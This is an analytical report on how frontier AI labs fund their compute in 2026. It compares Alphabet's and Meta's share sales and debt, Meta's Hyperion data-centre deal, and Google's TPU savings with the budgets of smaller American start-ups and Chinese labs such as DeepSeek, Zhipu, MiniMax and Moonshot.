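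Even so, the gap is about to widen. To meet their 2026 plans, Alphabet must spend $63 billion to $73 billion on capex in the fourth quarter and Meta $49 billion to $59 billion. If cash flow stayed at its third-quarter level, Alphabet would fall at least $21 billion short and Meta at least $16 billion. Advertising revenue usually rises during the holiday season, which would cover part of the shortfall. Next year looks harder. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Alphabet's capex is expected to reach $300 billion in 2027, while its operations brought in about $180 billion over the past 12 months.

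### Alphabet's share sale

Alphabet (2026) announced on June 1 that it planned to sell $80 billion of shares. The investment company Berkshire Hathaway agreed to buy $10 billion. Another $30 billion would come from a public offering, half in ordinary shares and half in preferred shares that convert into ordinary ones in 2029. Alphabet would sell the remaining $40 billion gradually on the stock market, starting in the third quarter.

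The full $80 billion that Alphabet plans to raise is the better measure of how much the plan helps its cash position. Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* argues that the relevant figure for investors is $50 billion, because about $30 billion would go on taxes that employees owe when they receive shares. If an employee is due 100 shares and owes 40% in tax, Alphabet hands over 60 shares and pays the tax from its own cash. Under the new plan, it also sells about 40 new shares to replace that cash. As Morningstar says, this money doesn't directly build data centres, but it lets Alphabet spend the cash it would have used for the taxes on something else.

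Alphabet then enlarged the plan. Gerut puts it at $84.8 billion, while Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026) puts it at $90 billion. The difference is probably the banks' option to buy extra shares. Both totals appear to include the $40 billion of gradual sales, which had not begun in June, so reports that Alphabet raised the money that month may be wrong about the full amount. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter and borrowed another $28.7 billion.

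This money was cheap by the standards of an independent lab. At the price Berkshire paid, about $350 per share, $85 billion is about 2% of Alphabet, while OpenAI sold about 14% of its equity to raise $122 billion.

Alphabet has also made spending commitments on the scale of Anthropic's. According to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), it has $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, for items such as chips, electricity and video rights, and $130.5 billion of leases that haven't started. Together they are about twice its annual revenue at the current pace, compared with 13 times for Anthropic's commitments. Alphabet has guaranteed another $98.5 billion for other companies' data centres and power equipment, so it can also help companies borrow when they would struggle to do so alone.

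### Meta's bonds and the Hyperion data centre

Meta borrowed money before turning to shareholders. It sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and raised another $24.9 billion from debt in the second quarter of 2026. Its long-term debt rose from $58.7 billion at the end of 2025 to $83.7 billion in June 2026.

Meta also arranged for another company to borrow on its behalf. In October 2025 it announced a deal with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to pay for Hyperion, a huge data centre in Louisiana. The deal works like this:

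1. Meta put the land and unfinished buildings into a joint venture. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of it and Meta owns 20%.
2. Beignet Investor, a special-purpose vehicle on Blue Owl's side, borrowed about $27 billion by selling bonds. The asset manager PIMCO bought most of them.
3. The joint venture spends the money on buildings, power, cooling and network connections. Meta manages the construction and provides its own chips.
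4. Meta rents the finished site, at first for four years, with options to extend. Its rent gives the joint venture the income that ultimately repays the bondholders.
5. Meta guarantees part of the site's value for the first 16 years of operation. If it leaves and the site is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a limit.

If the agreed amount were $20 billion when Meta decided to leave, and the site were then worth $14 billion, Meta would owe $6 billion, provided this was under the limit. Without the guarantee, investors would risk a tenant with a four-year lease leaving them with a giant building in rural Louisiana that nobody else wanted.

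Beignet is the borrower, so its bonds don't appear in Meta's long-term debt. But the bonds carry interest of 6.58%, roughly one percentage point more than Meta paid on its own long-term bonds that month. On $27 billion, the extra point costs about $270 million a year, which Meta's rent must cover. In return, Meta can leave early if it needs less capacity, although the guarantee makes leaving expensive when data centres are losing value.

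Anthropic's lease of Google chips has a similar structure, but Broadcom guarantees most of the debt. Meta is rich enough to provide the guarantee itself.

Debt was still not enough, so on October 26, 2026, Meta announced plans to sell up to $95 billion of stock, its first new stock since 2013, according to *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026). Meta offered about $35 billion at once, including $22.5 billion of ordinary shares sold through forward agreements, under which a company normally settles the terms first and receives the cash later. The other $60 billion or so would come from gradual sales of non-voting shares, which Meta expects to begin trading in early 2027, according to *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* (Almazora, 2026).

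Meta had $82.5 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, so it was in no danger of missing a payment. But it had about $825 billion of future commitments, just over three times its annual revenue at the current pace.

### What Google saves by designing its own chips

Google gets more computing for its money than Meta does. It has used its own TPU chips since 2015 and trains Gemini on them. A company that buys Nvidia's chips also pays Nvidia's profit margin, and Nvidia keeps more than 70 cents of every dollar of sales as gross profit. Google still pays Broadcom to help design TPUs and the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them, but their combined margins are smaller.

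The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2025 that owning and running a seventh-generation TPU cost Google about 44% less than a comparable Nvidia GB200 chip. The TPU is about 8% slower at its rated peak. Allowing for that, Google pays about 39% less for the same amount of calculation:

1 − (0.56 ÷ 0.92) ≈ 0.39

At that rate, computing that would cost another lab $10 billion costs Google about $6 billion. The estimate is a year old, and it depends on prices that the companies don't publish. A chip's rated peak performance is also a poor guide to how much work it does in practice, which depends heavily on software. Most AI developers write software for Nvidia's chips, so Google has had to build and maintain much of its own.

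Demand for TPUs from other companies is the best sign that the advantage is real. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter and its operating income tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Alphabet told investors that sales of TPU systems contributed meaningfully to the growth. Customers are helping to pay for a chip programme that Google needs for its own models anyway.

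A new lab can't easily copy this. Designing a competitive chip takes years and costs a lot before the first one works, so it only makes sense for a company that will use a huge number of chips. Google had that demand from search and advertising long before it had Gemini. Meta designs chips too, but it still buys heavily from Nvidia and AMD.

### What the money has produced

Google's models are among the most capable available, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says the Gemini app has reached 1 billion users. Money alone doesn't explain this, because Google had far more cash than OpenAI when ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and still needed years to catch up. Google also had a strong research base. It bought DeepMind in 2014, and its researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017.

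Meta's experience, more than Google's, suggests that money is not enough. Its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025, and Meta responded by spending even more. In June 2025 it paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new lab. It offered some researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million. The company-wide cost of share-based pay was 52% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, though the number of employees had fallen slightly.

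From July 2025 to September 2026, Meta also spent about $127 billion on capex. Its AI lab released Muse Wonder to the public in October 2026. In Meta's third-quarter results, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called it "our first frontier model". If he is right, Meta ended 2025 without a frontier model despite spending $72 billion on capex that year. By comparison, Anthropic seems to have used up only about $10 billion of outside money in total before October 2026.

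Zuckerberg has an interest in calling the model a success, and Meta has few customers who could confirm it. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse, a personal agent, in its first six weeks, and Zuckerberg estimated that about a quarter of them used it on a typical day. That is a decent start for a new product, but small for a company whose apps reach billions of people. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects its AI businesses to start adding revenue in 2027.

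Meta's AI spending has already helped its advertising business. Its average price per ad rose 14% in the third quarter, and Meta attributes part of the increase to its AI systems but doesn't say how much. Systems that choose ads don't need a frontier language model, so these gains are weak evidence of the lab's success.

Capital was clearly not enough for Meta in 2025. It may have been enough with a delay, since Meta released a model it was willing to call frontier about 16 months after setting up its new lab. The comparison with Anthropic is somewhat unfair because much of Meta's hardware serves advertising, so Llama 4's developers may have had fewer chips than Meta's total spending suggests. But Meta could have given them more, and having money isn't enough if a company spends it on the wrong things.

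I think the more likely explanation is that Meta lacked people who knew how to build a frontier model, and that hiring them took time even when it offered extraordinary pay.

### How patient is a parent company?

A parent company can wait longer for results than most investors would. Meta increased its lab's budget after Llama 4, whereas an independent lab might have struggled to raise its next round after a similar release. Google supported DeepMind and its own chip programme for years before either was central to its business. A lab with a patient owner can try research that may fail, and it doesn't have to time its releases to impress investors.

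But the lab has to compete for the parent's money, and that competition has become tougher. Meta's virtual-reality division, Reality Labs, lost $8.6 billion in the first half of 2026. Meta had tolerated such losses for years, which suggests that a parent company can be patient. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that in October Meta then said it would move some of the division's investment to AI. This benefited Meta's AI researchers, but managers could one day move money away from them too.

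Shareholders have given up money too. Meta spent $26.3 billion buying back shares in 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026. Alphabet bought back no shares in the third quarter. Meta also cut about 8,000 jobs in May, and it took a $9.9 billion charge in the third quarter for a settlement over teenagers' mental health. Meta has to fund its AI lab from the same money that covers its social networks' legal costs, which an independent lab wouldn't have.

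Within Google, DeepMind competes for chips as well as cash. Alphabet said in June that customers wanted more AI services than it could supply. Google Cloud can't rent out the chips that DeepMind uses for experiments. Cloud's profits are rising fast, so managers who care about next quarter's results have a good reason to give the chips to paying customers.

Shareholders can't easily force either company to change course. Meta designed its new shares without votes so that it could raise money while Zuckerberg kept control. But shareholders can sell. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading on October 28, erasing more than $280 billion of market value, after the company reported slower growth in search and another quarter of negative cash flow. A lower share price did little direct harm to Alphabet's AI budget when the company paid for everything from its own cash. Now that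 it is selling shares to help pay for data centres, each fall means it must give up more of the company to raise the same amount.

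## Start-ups that could not raise enough, and those still trying

In 2024 three well-funded start-ups stopped trying to train frontier models, and their leaders joined larger companies that could afford the chips. In each case the larger company licensed the start-up's technology and hired its people without buying the business. Competition regulators soon began to examine deals of this kind. The payments in the table come from press reports.

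| | Inflection | Adept | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal | Microsoft, March 2024 | Amazon, June 2024 | Google, August 2024 |
| Raised beforehand | About $1.5 billion | About $415 million | About $193 million |
| Reported payment | About $650 million | About $330 million | About $2.7 billion |
| Who left | Two of three founders and most of about 70 staff | The chief executive, other founders and part of the team | Both founders and about 30 of roughly 130 staff |
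| What remained | A company selling AI software to businesses | A small company making AI agents | A chatbot app that relies on other companies' models |

### Was it the money or the sales?

Inflection had the most money of the three and was closest to the frontier. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. Two weeks before the Microsoft deal, it released a model that came close to OpenAI's GPT-4 in Inflection's own tests, with 40% of the training compute. About a million people a day used its free chatbot, Pi, but Inflection had almost no revenue.

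Suleyman expected training to become much more expensive, and told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that Inflection would train models 100 times larger than the best of the day within 18 months. The company was assembling 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips for this. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026* puts a frontier system for 2024 at 100,000 H100s, costing $5 billion to $7 billion. At that price, Inflection's chips would cost $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion, which was most or all of what it had raised, and would make up about a fifth of a frontier system. In December 2025 Suleyman, by then running Microsoft's AI division, said that staying at the frontier would cost hundreds of billions of dollars over five to ten years.

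Still, Inflection had raised $1.3 billion only nine months before the deal and probably had much of it left. It gave up because it saw no way to earn the next few billion, so weak sales are the better explanation.

Adept wanted to build AI agents that operate business software, and it trained its own models for them. When it announced its deal with Amazon, the company explained that doing both would have meant devoting a lot of attention to raising money. David Luan, its chief executive, later told The Verge that each of the big research problems he wanted to solve needed a computing cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. Adept had raised slightly less in total than the $433 million that Anthropic spent on compute in 2023 alone. It also had no widely available product, so investors had little reason to provide the additional money it needed.

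Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users, who chatted with invented characters. But few of them paid, and its expected revenue for 2024 was reportedly below $20 million. The company said in its announcement that it no longer needed to train its own models because good ones were now available from other companies. Dominic Perella, who took over as interim chief executive, told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become "insanely expensive".

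Google's payment was about 14 times the $193 million that Character.AI's investors had put in. A company worth that much to Google could surely have raised more from investors, though perhaps not the billions it would have needed. Google reportedly paid so much largely to rehire Noam Shazeer, the Character.AI founder who had helped invent the transformer at Google.

Lack of capital explains Adept's exit fairly well and Character.AI's in part, but it explains Inflection's poorly. Lack of capital is hard to separate from lack of revenue, because investors fund research when they expect sales later. Anthropic also had little revenue in 2023, but Amazon and Google funded it.

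### Four independents in late 2026

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving his role as OpenAI's chief scientist, has raised billions of dollars without a product or revenue. Investors are betting on Sutskever, whose research helped start the current era of AI.

SSI has probably raised between $7 billion and $12 billion, depending on whether the reported total of $7 billion already includes Nvidia's investment. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives the $7 billion total and separately reports that Nvidia invested about $5 billion, though Nvidia has not disclosed the amount. According to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), the data company PitchBook counted $7 billion before the Nvidia deal, but the known rounds, $1 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025, add up to only $3 billion.

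SSI at first relied mainly on Google's TPU chips. In July, Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI's agreement with Nvidia gives it access to large numbers of Nvidia's chips, and that SSI expects its compute to grow tenfold within 12 months. In late August, Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, said a first model was about a week away. Nobody can tell how SSI compares with the frontier until outsiders can test its work.

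Mistral, a French lab founded in 2023, is a more ordinary business, with more than 125 large companies as customers, including Airbus and HSBC. It raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, which calls the round the largest share sale ever by a European technology company. Investors received about 14% of Mistral, the same share that OpenAI sold in March for about 35 times as much. Mistral also runs its own computing capacity in Europe. In 2025 it announced plans to start with 18,000 Nvidia chips at a site near Paris, compared with about 325,000 in Anthropic's first deal with SpaceX.

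Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, runs Thinking Machines Lab, which raised about $2 billion in July 2025. In March 2026, Nvidia invested an undisclosed sum, and the lab announced that it would deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation systems, starting in early 2027 (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026). A gigawatt is as much capacity as SpaceX's AI data centres had in early 2026.

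Thinking Machines will need more money to use that much capacity. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) describes talks in September about raising $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money. Many outlets had reported only $1 billion because they copied an early version of the story. The lab was still negotiating in November, and the venture capital firm Accel was due to lead a $5 billion round, according to *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (孙, 2026).

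Reflection AI, founded by two former DeepMind researchers, raised $2 billion in October 2025 in a round that Nvidia led. By the spring of 2026, newspapers were reporting funding talks at a valuation of $20 billion or more. The company rents computing capacity from SpaceX and plans to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

These labs have built capable models, but not frontier ones. Thinking Machines' newest model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 31 in November on an index of coding, science and office-work tests, level with Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 46. Artificial Analysis also noted that Inkling 2 Small would rank first among open-weight models from outside China once its weights were released,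 so neither Mistral nor Reflection had an open model that scored as high.

| Lab | Raised, $ billion | Main source of compute | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | About 6.8 | Its own sites in Europe | No open model scoring 31 or more |
| SSI | 7 to 12 | Google's chips, now Nvidia's too | Unknown |
| Thinking Machines | Over 2, with about 5 more under discussion | Nvidia, at least 1 gigawatt from 2027 | Best model scores 31 |
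| Reflection AI | Over 2 | Rented from SpaceX | No open model scoring 31 or more |

The figure for Mistral is the sum of its announced rounds, about €5.8 billion including some debt, converted at $1.17 to the euro. The four labs have together raised roughly $18 billion to $23 billion since they were founded, not counting deals still under discussion. Anthropic spent about $19 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI expects to spend about $80 billion over the whole year, so the total the four labs have raised would cover its costs for about three months.

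That comparison overstates how hopeless their position is, since Anthropic seems to have spent only about $10 billion of outside money, and SSI may have raised that much already. But Anthropic's compute bill grew along with its sales, while a newcomer must pay tens of billions of dollars for compute before it has the customers to cover it.

### A decent model is cheap to train

The calculation that trains a model like Thinking Machines' first one, Inkling, costs surprisingly little. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), the model has 975 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but uses only 41 billion of them for each token, or piece of text. The lab trained it on 45 trillion tokens. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token:

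6 × (41 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

Under Epoch AI's assumptions about chip prices and efficiency, such a run costs about $25 million, with a full range of $13 million to $62 million. This excludes the later training that teaches the model to reason and follow instructions. Even if the main run was only a tenth of Inkling's development compute, the total would be about $250 million, an eighth of the lab's first funding round.

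A lack of money clearly did not stop Thinking Machines from releasing a model. But *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the lab itself admitted Inkling was not the best model available. In the last phase of training, the lab used data generated by existing open models, including a competitor's earlier Kimi model, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A lab can save a lot of money by training on data from models that others have paid to develop, though this is less useful if it is trying to overtake them.

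### What $35 billion to $45 billion would buy

Matching the leaders costs far more. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026* estimated in June 2025 that a frontier training system for 2026 would cost $35 billion to $45 billion to build. It based this on OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, which was due to have 400,000 Nvidia chips and draw one gigawatt of power. The last column below divides each system's total cost by its number of chips, so the cost per chip includes the buildings, cooling and network.

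| Year | Frontier system | Cost, $ billion | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 5–7 | $50,000–70,000 |
| 2025 | 100,000 chips in GB200 racks | 7–11 | $70,000–110,000 |
| 2026 | 400,000 chips in GB200 or similar racks | 35–45 | $88,000–113,000 |

Most of the increase in 2026 comes from quadrupling the number of chips. A company that already had a 2025 system could extend it for $30 billion to $35 billion, so a newcomer would pay up to about $10 billion more than an existing competitor.

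The estimate assumes that the largest system any lab owns sets the standard for everyone else, so a lab with half as many chips would fall behind. It also assumes that old chips are a poor substitute for new ones, because H100s work in tightly linked groups of eight, while the newer racks link 72. A large reasoning model that doesn't fit in one group produces text slowly, and reinforcement learning requires it to produce huge amounts of text. Finally, the estimate assumes that the chips must be in one place, although it allows that very fast connections between sites could make several data centres work as one.

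Building the site takes at least nine months and installing the hardware another two or three, so a lab that wanted the system in 2026 had to raise the money in 2025, before it could know whether its next model would sell.

On this basis, the estimate predicted that only Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta could have frontier compute in 2026. Epoch AI tracks the same five labs as the frontier today. But Anthropic reached the frontier by renting its chips rather than building a $40 billion system.

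### What renting changes

Anthropic's first contract with SpaceX cost about $3,846 per chip per month. At that price, renting the whole 400,000-chip system would cost $1.5 billion a month, or $4.6 billion for a three-month training run. That is about a ninth of the cost of building the system, and Thinking Machines could just about pay for the run with the funding round it is negotiating.

The lab would have nothing left for experiments. Final training runs accounted for roughly a tenth to a quarter of R&D compute spending at the companies Epoch AI studied. If the same share held for a $4.6 billion run, development would cost $18 billion to $46 billion in total, about as much as building the system. A lab could spend less by running its experiments on fewer or older chips, or by using the large system for less than three months. Still, renting helps most when a lab can earn money from the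 chips as soon as training ends.

Owners of large data centres also want some assurance that the tenant can pay. Even SpaceX's unusually flexible terms committed Anthropic to as much as $7.5 billion of rent, more than Thinking Machines is trying to raise in total. A supplier's support can give owners that assurance, which is one reason Nvidia's backing may be worth more to these labs than the cash alone.

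A better method could also reduce how much money a lab needs. Globes reports speculation that SSI has found a way for a model to keep learning after training, by updating its own parameters as it reads. If that works, a model might improve with much less compute. However, a commenter on *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026* argues that even such a breakthrough might not be enough. Ideas leak, or other labs discover them independently, as happened after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. Competitors that already have the chips could then build a stronger version while SSI was still waiting for its data centre. SSI's deal with Nvidia shortens that wait.

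### What a smaller lab can do instead

Thinking Machines has chosen to specialise. Its Tinker service lets businesses train a model further on their own data, and the company is not currently trying to beat OpenAI or Anthropic on general tests. In one demonstration, Inkling 2 Small adapted a much smaller model to a new task in just over four hours for $426, and cut that model's prediction errors on new data by about 15%. A bank or a law firm might prefer a cheap model trained for its work to a better general one. The danger is that the next frontier model does the same work without special training.

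Mistral and Thinking Machines both release open-weight models. This appeals to customers who want to keep sensitive data on their own machines, or who worry that a supplier might raise prices or withdraw a model. But a lab that gives away its weights can't charge for each use, and other companies can offer the same model more cheaply, so the lab has to earn its money from something else. Thinking Machines charges $1.50 to $3 per million tokens for training on Tinker, compared with $1 per million tokens generated by Inkling 2 Small.

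Mistral has also gained government support by presenting itself as Europe's alternative to American AI. The Scaleup Europe Fund co-led its latest round, and *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the fund as the European Commission's. Luxembourg joined as a new investor, and France's state investment bank, Bpifrance, invested again. European governments would rather not depend entirely on foreign models, so they have reasons to fund Mistral even if it never catches up. But the sums so far are modest. The whole €3 billion round, most of which may have come from private investors, would cover about one month of Anthropic's compute.

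Some labs rent chips from a rival. SSI used Google's chips under a large supply agreement, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026), and Google's parent also owned shares in SSI. Reflection rents from SpaceX. Renting from a rival is often the quickest way to get chips, but the rival may want them back for its own models. Anthropic takes the same risk with Google and SpaceX, but has far more revenue to spend on a replacement.

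The last option is to sell, as Inflection, Adept and Character.AI effectively did. Character.AI's investors did very well because Google valued a few of its researchers at far more than the company's revenue justified. A small lab can also refuse to sell and still lose the people who made it attractive to buyers. SSI reportedly turned down an offer from Meta in 2025, and Meta then hired SSI's chief executive, Daniel Gross. Thinking Machines lost one co-founder to Meta that October and others to OpenAI in January 2026.

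## DeepSeek and other Chinese labs: competing with less money

People who think a frontier lab doesn't need much capital often cite DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on many tests. DeepSeek said the model cost less than $6 million to train. In October 2026 the lab raised about $15 billion.

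### What the $5.6 million paid for

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains the calculation, which multiplies chip time by an assumed rent:

2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 per hour = $5,576,000

The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, used 2,664,000 of the hours. DeepSeek spent another 119,000 hours training the model to handle longer text and only 5,000 on the last stage, which teaches it to follow instructions and reason. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips could do all of this in 57 days.

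DeepSeek said the total excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. A complete H100 system cost $50,000 to $70,000 per chip in 2024, so a cluster of that size would cost $100 million to $140 million. The total also excludes the cost of making another DeepSeek model, from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

At the companies Epoch AI studied, the final training run took a tenth to a quarter of development compute. If the same was true at DeepSeek, the compute for developing V3 cost $22 million to $56 million. This is a rough guess, since DeepSeek may have worked differently.

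The $5.6 million itself is believable. Standard formulas predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model like V3, according to *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), which concludes that DeepSeek did not escape the usual relationship between a model's size and its training cost. The rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token gives a similar picture:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

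To pretrain V3 in 2,664,000 chip-hours, DeepSeek had to run its chips at about 35% of the peak speed that Epoch AI uses in its estimates, which is the top of the range Epoch AI considers realistic. DeepSeek reached this speed partly by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process faster. It also designed V3 to use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. This was very good engineering, but other labs could do it too.

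OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss cost even less to train. It took 2.1 million H100 hours, according to a table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), or $4.2 million at DeepSeek's assumed rent. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released six months before V3, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. V3 was cheaper than Sonnet, but by much less than a comparison between V3's final run and an American lab's whole budget would suggest.

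### From a hedge fund's profits to $15 billion

DeepSeek could work without outside investors because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, already had a profitable business. He co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using computer models, and used its money to start DeepSeek in 2023. High-Flyer had also bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted their export to China in 2022.

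A successful fund can pay for a small lab quite easily. Suppose a fund manages $8 billion for its clients and charges 1% a year plus a fifth of any profit. In a year when it makes 20%, it collects $80 million in fixed fees and $320 million of the profit. If the fund spends half of that $400 million on costs and traders' pay, the owner can still give a lab $200 million without asking anyone's permission. That $200 million would have been more than enough for V3, but it would cover less than two days of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026.

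Liang eventually needed more money, and DeepSeek completed its first outside funding round in June 2026, at a valuation above $50 billion. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang led the round himself, which helped him keep control. He repeatedly told investors that he remained committed to building artificial general intelligence.

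DeepSeek sought much more money in its October round. It first targeted 50 billion yuan and then doubled that to about 100 billion ($15 billion), according to a Shanghai newspaper report relayed by Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). The internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among the largest prospective investors. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) reports that DeepSeek completed the round, citing the Wall Street Journal. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* gives a total of nearly $16 billion and lists powerful state-backed institutions among the investors.

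DeepSeek plans to spend the money on training, computing capacity and staff, and it is building a large data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. An analyst quoted by the Shanghai newspaper believes DeepSeek is already training models with more than 2 trillion parameters, three times as many as V3. The same analyst expects most leading Chinese models to have 5 trillion to 8 trillion parameters next year.

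At its current prices, DeepSeek would struggle to cover that spending with revenue from customers. In one month-long biology project, AI agents processed about 75 billion tokens with DeepSeek's models. At list prices, the V4 Pro usage cost $3,225 and the usage of the cheaper V4.1 Flash cost $114, according to *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026). The average was around 4 cents per million tokens, although about 98% of the tokens were cached text, which AI companies usually sell at a large discount.

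### What Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot spend

Two of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax, had to publish accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The table compares figures from their listing documents with those of the American labs. Zhipu's figures are converted at 7.2 yuan to the dollar.

| Company and period | Revenue, $ billion | Research and development, $ billion | R&D per $1 of revenue |
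|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, 2024 | 0.04 | 0.30 | $7.00 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 0.05 | 0.18 | $3.40 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 13 | 19 | $1.50 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16.3 | 9.7 | $0.60 |

Zhipu and MiniMax spent very little by American standards, but a lot relative to their sales. Zhipu's ratio of research spending to sales was almost five times OpenAI's. It lost about $410 million in 2024, more than nine times its revenue. MiniMax lost $512 million in the first nine months of 2025, but much of this came from revaluing investors' shares, as at Anthropic. Without that and other non-cash items, it lost about $186 million.

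The gap is just as wide for R&D compute. OpenAI spent 23 times as much on it as Zhipu and 35 times as much as MiniMax over comparable periods. Individual training stages can still be cheap for companies of this size. MiniMax trained its M1 model with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, for three weeks on 512 H800 chips. This stage cost $530,000, at about $2 an hour per chip.

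Zhipu's listing raised about $560 million and MiniMax's raised about $620 million. Together, the proceeds would have paid for 11 days of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is private and publishes no accounts. At the end of 2025, Chinese media reported that its founder, Yang Zhilin, had told staff the company had just raised $500 million and held more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in cash. That was less than DeepSeek raised ten months later, but Moonshot's models were among the best in China.

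### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the top open-weight model on Artificial Analysis' index in November 2026. It scored below the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is hard to tell from the difference in points how many months behind it was.

In July, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published a more detailed comparison, which tested the cyber-attack skills of an earlier version, Kimi K3. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the results.

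| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: tasks, out of 41, in which the model gained the power to run any code it chose | 0 | About 20 |
| Simulated company network: average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Simulated company network: completed attempts, out of 10 | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 scored 32% overall on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model, but it still failed at the hardest tasks, which the leading closed models could often do. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would have seen a smaller difference. Hacking may also be an unusually weak area for Kimi, and Moonshot has since released a newer model.

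Commentators usually describe the gap between American and Chinese models as a length of time. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says that the American lead is growing from between three and six months to about nine. Both estimates are informed judgements rather than test results.

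Both figures probably understate the gap between the labs themselves, because American companies don't release all their models. Anthropic has disclosed three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The last scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, on the company's own measure of general ability, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, but an open-weight lab that publishes its best work quickly holds less back.

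### Short of money or short of chips?

Chinese labs have less money than American ones, and US export restrictions also prevent them from freely buying the best chips. More investment would solve only the first problem.

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how serious the chip shortage is. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity for Epoch AI. They used satellite images to count the cooling equipment on the roofs. How much heat that equipment can remove shows roughly how much power the computers use, and Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales suggest which chips are inside. They concluded that about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and some older ones were operating there. Each 910C does about 76% of the work of an H100, so the whole site was equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

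This makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centres in China, with about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the world. The estimate has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

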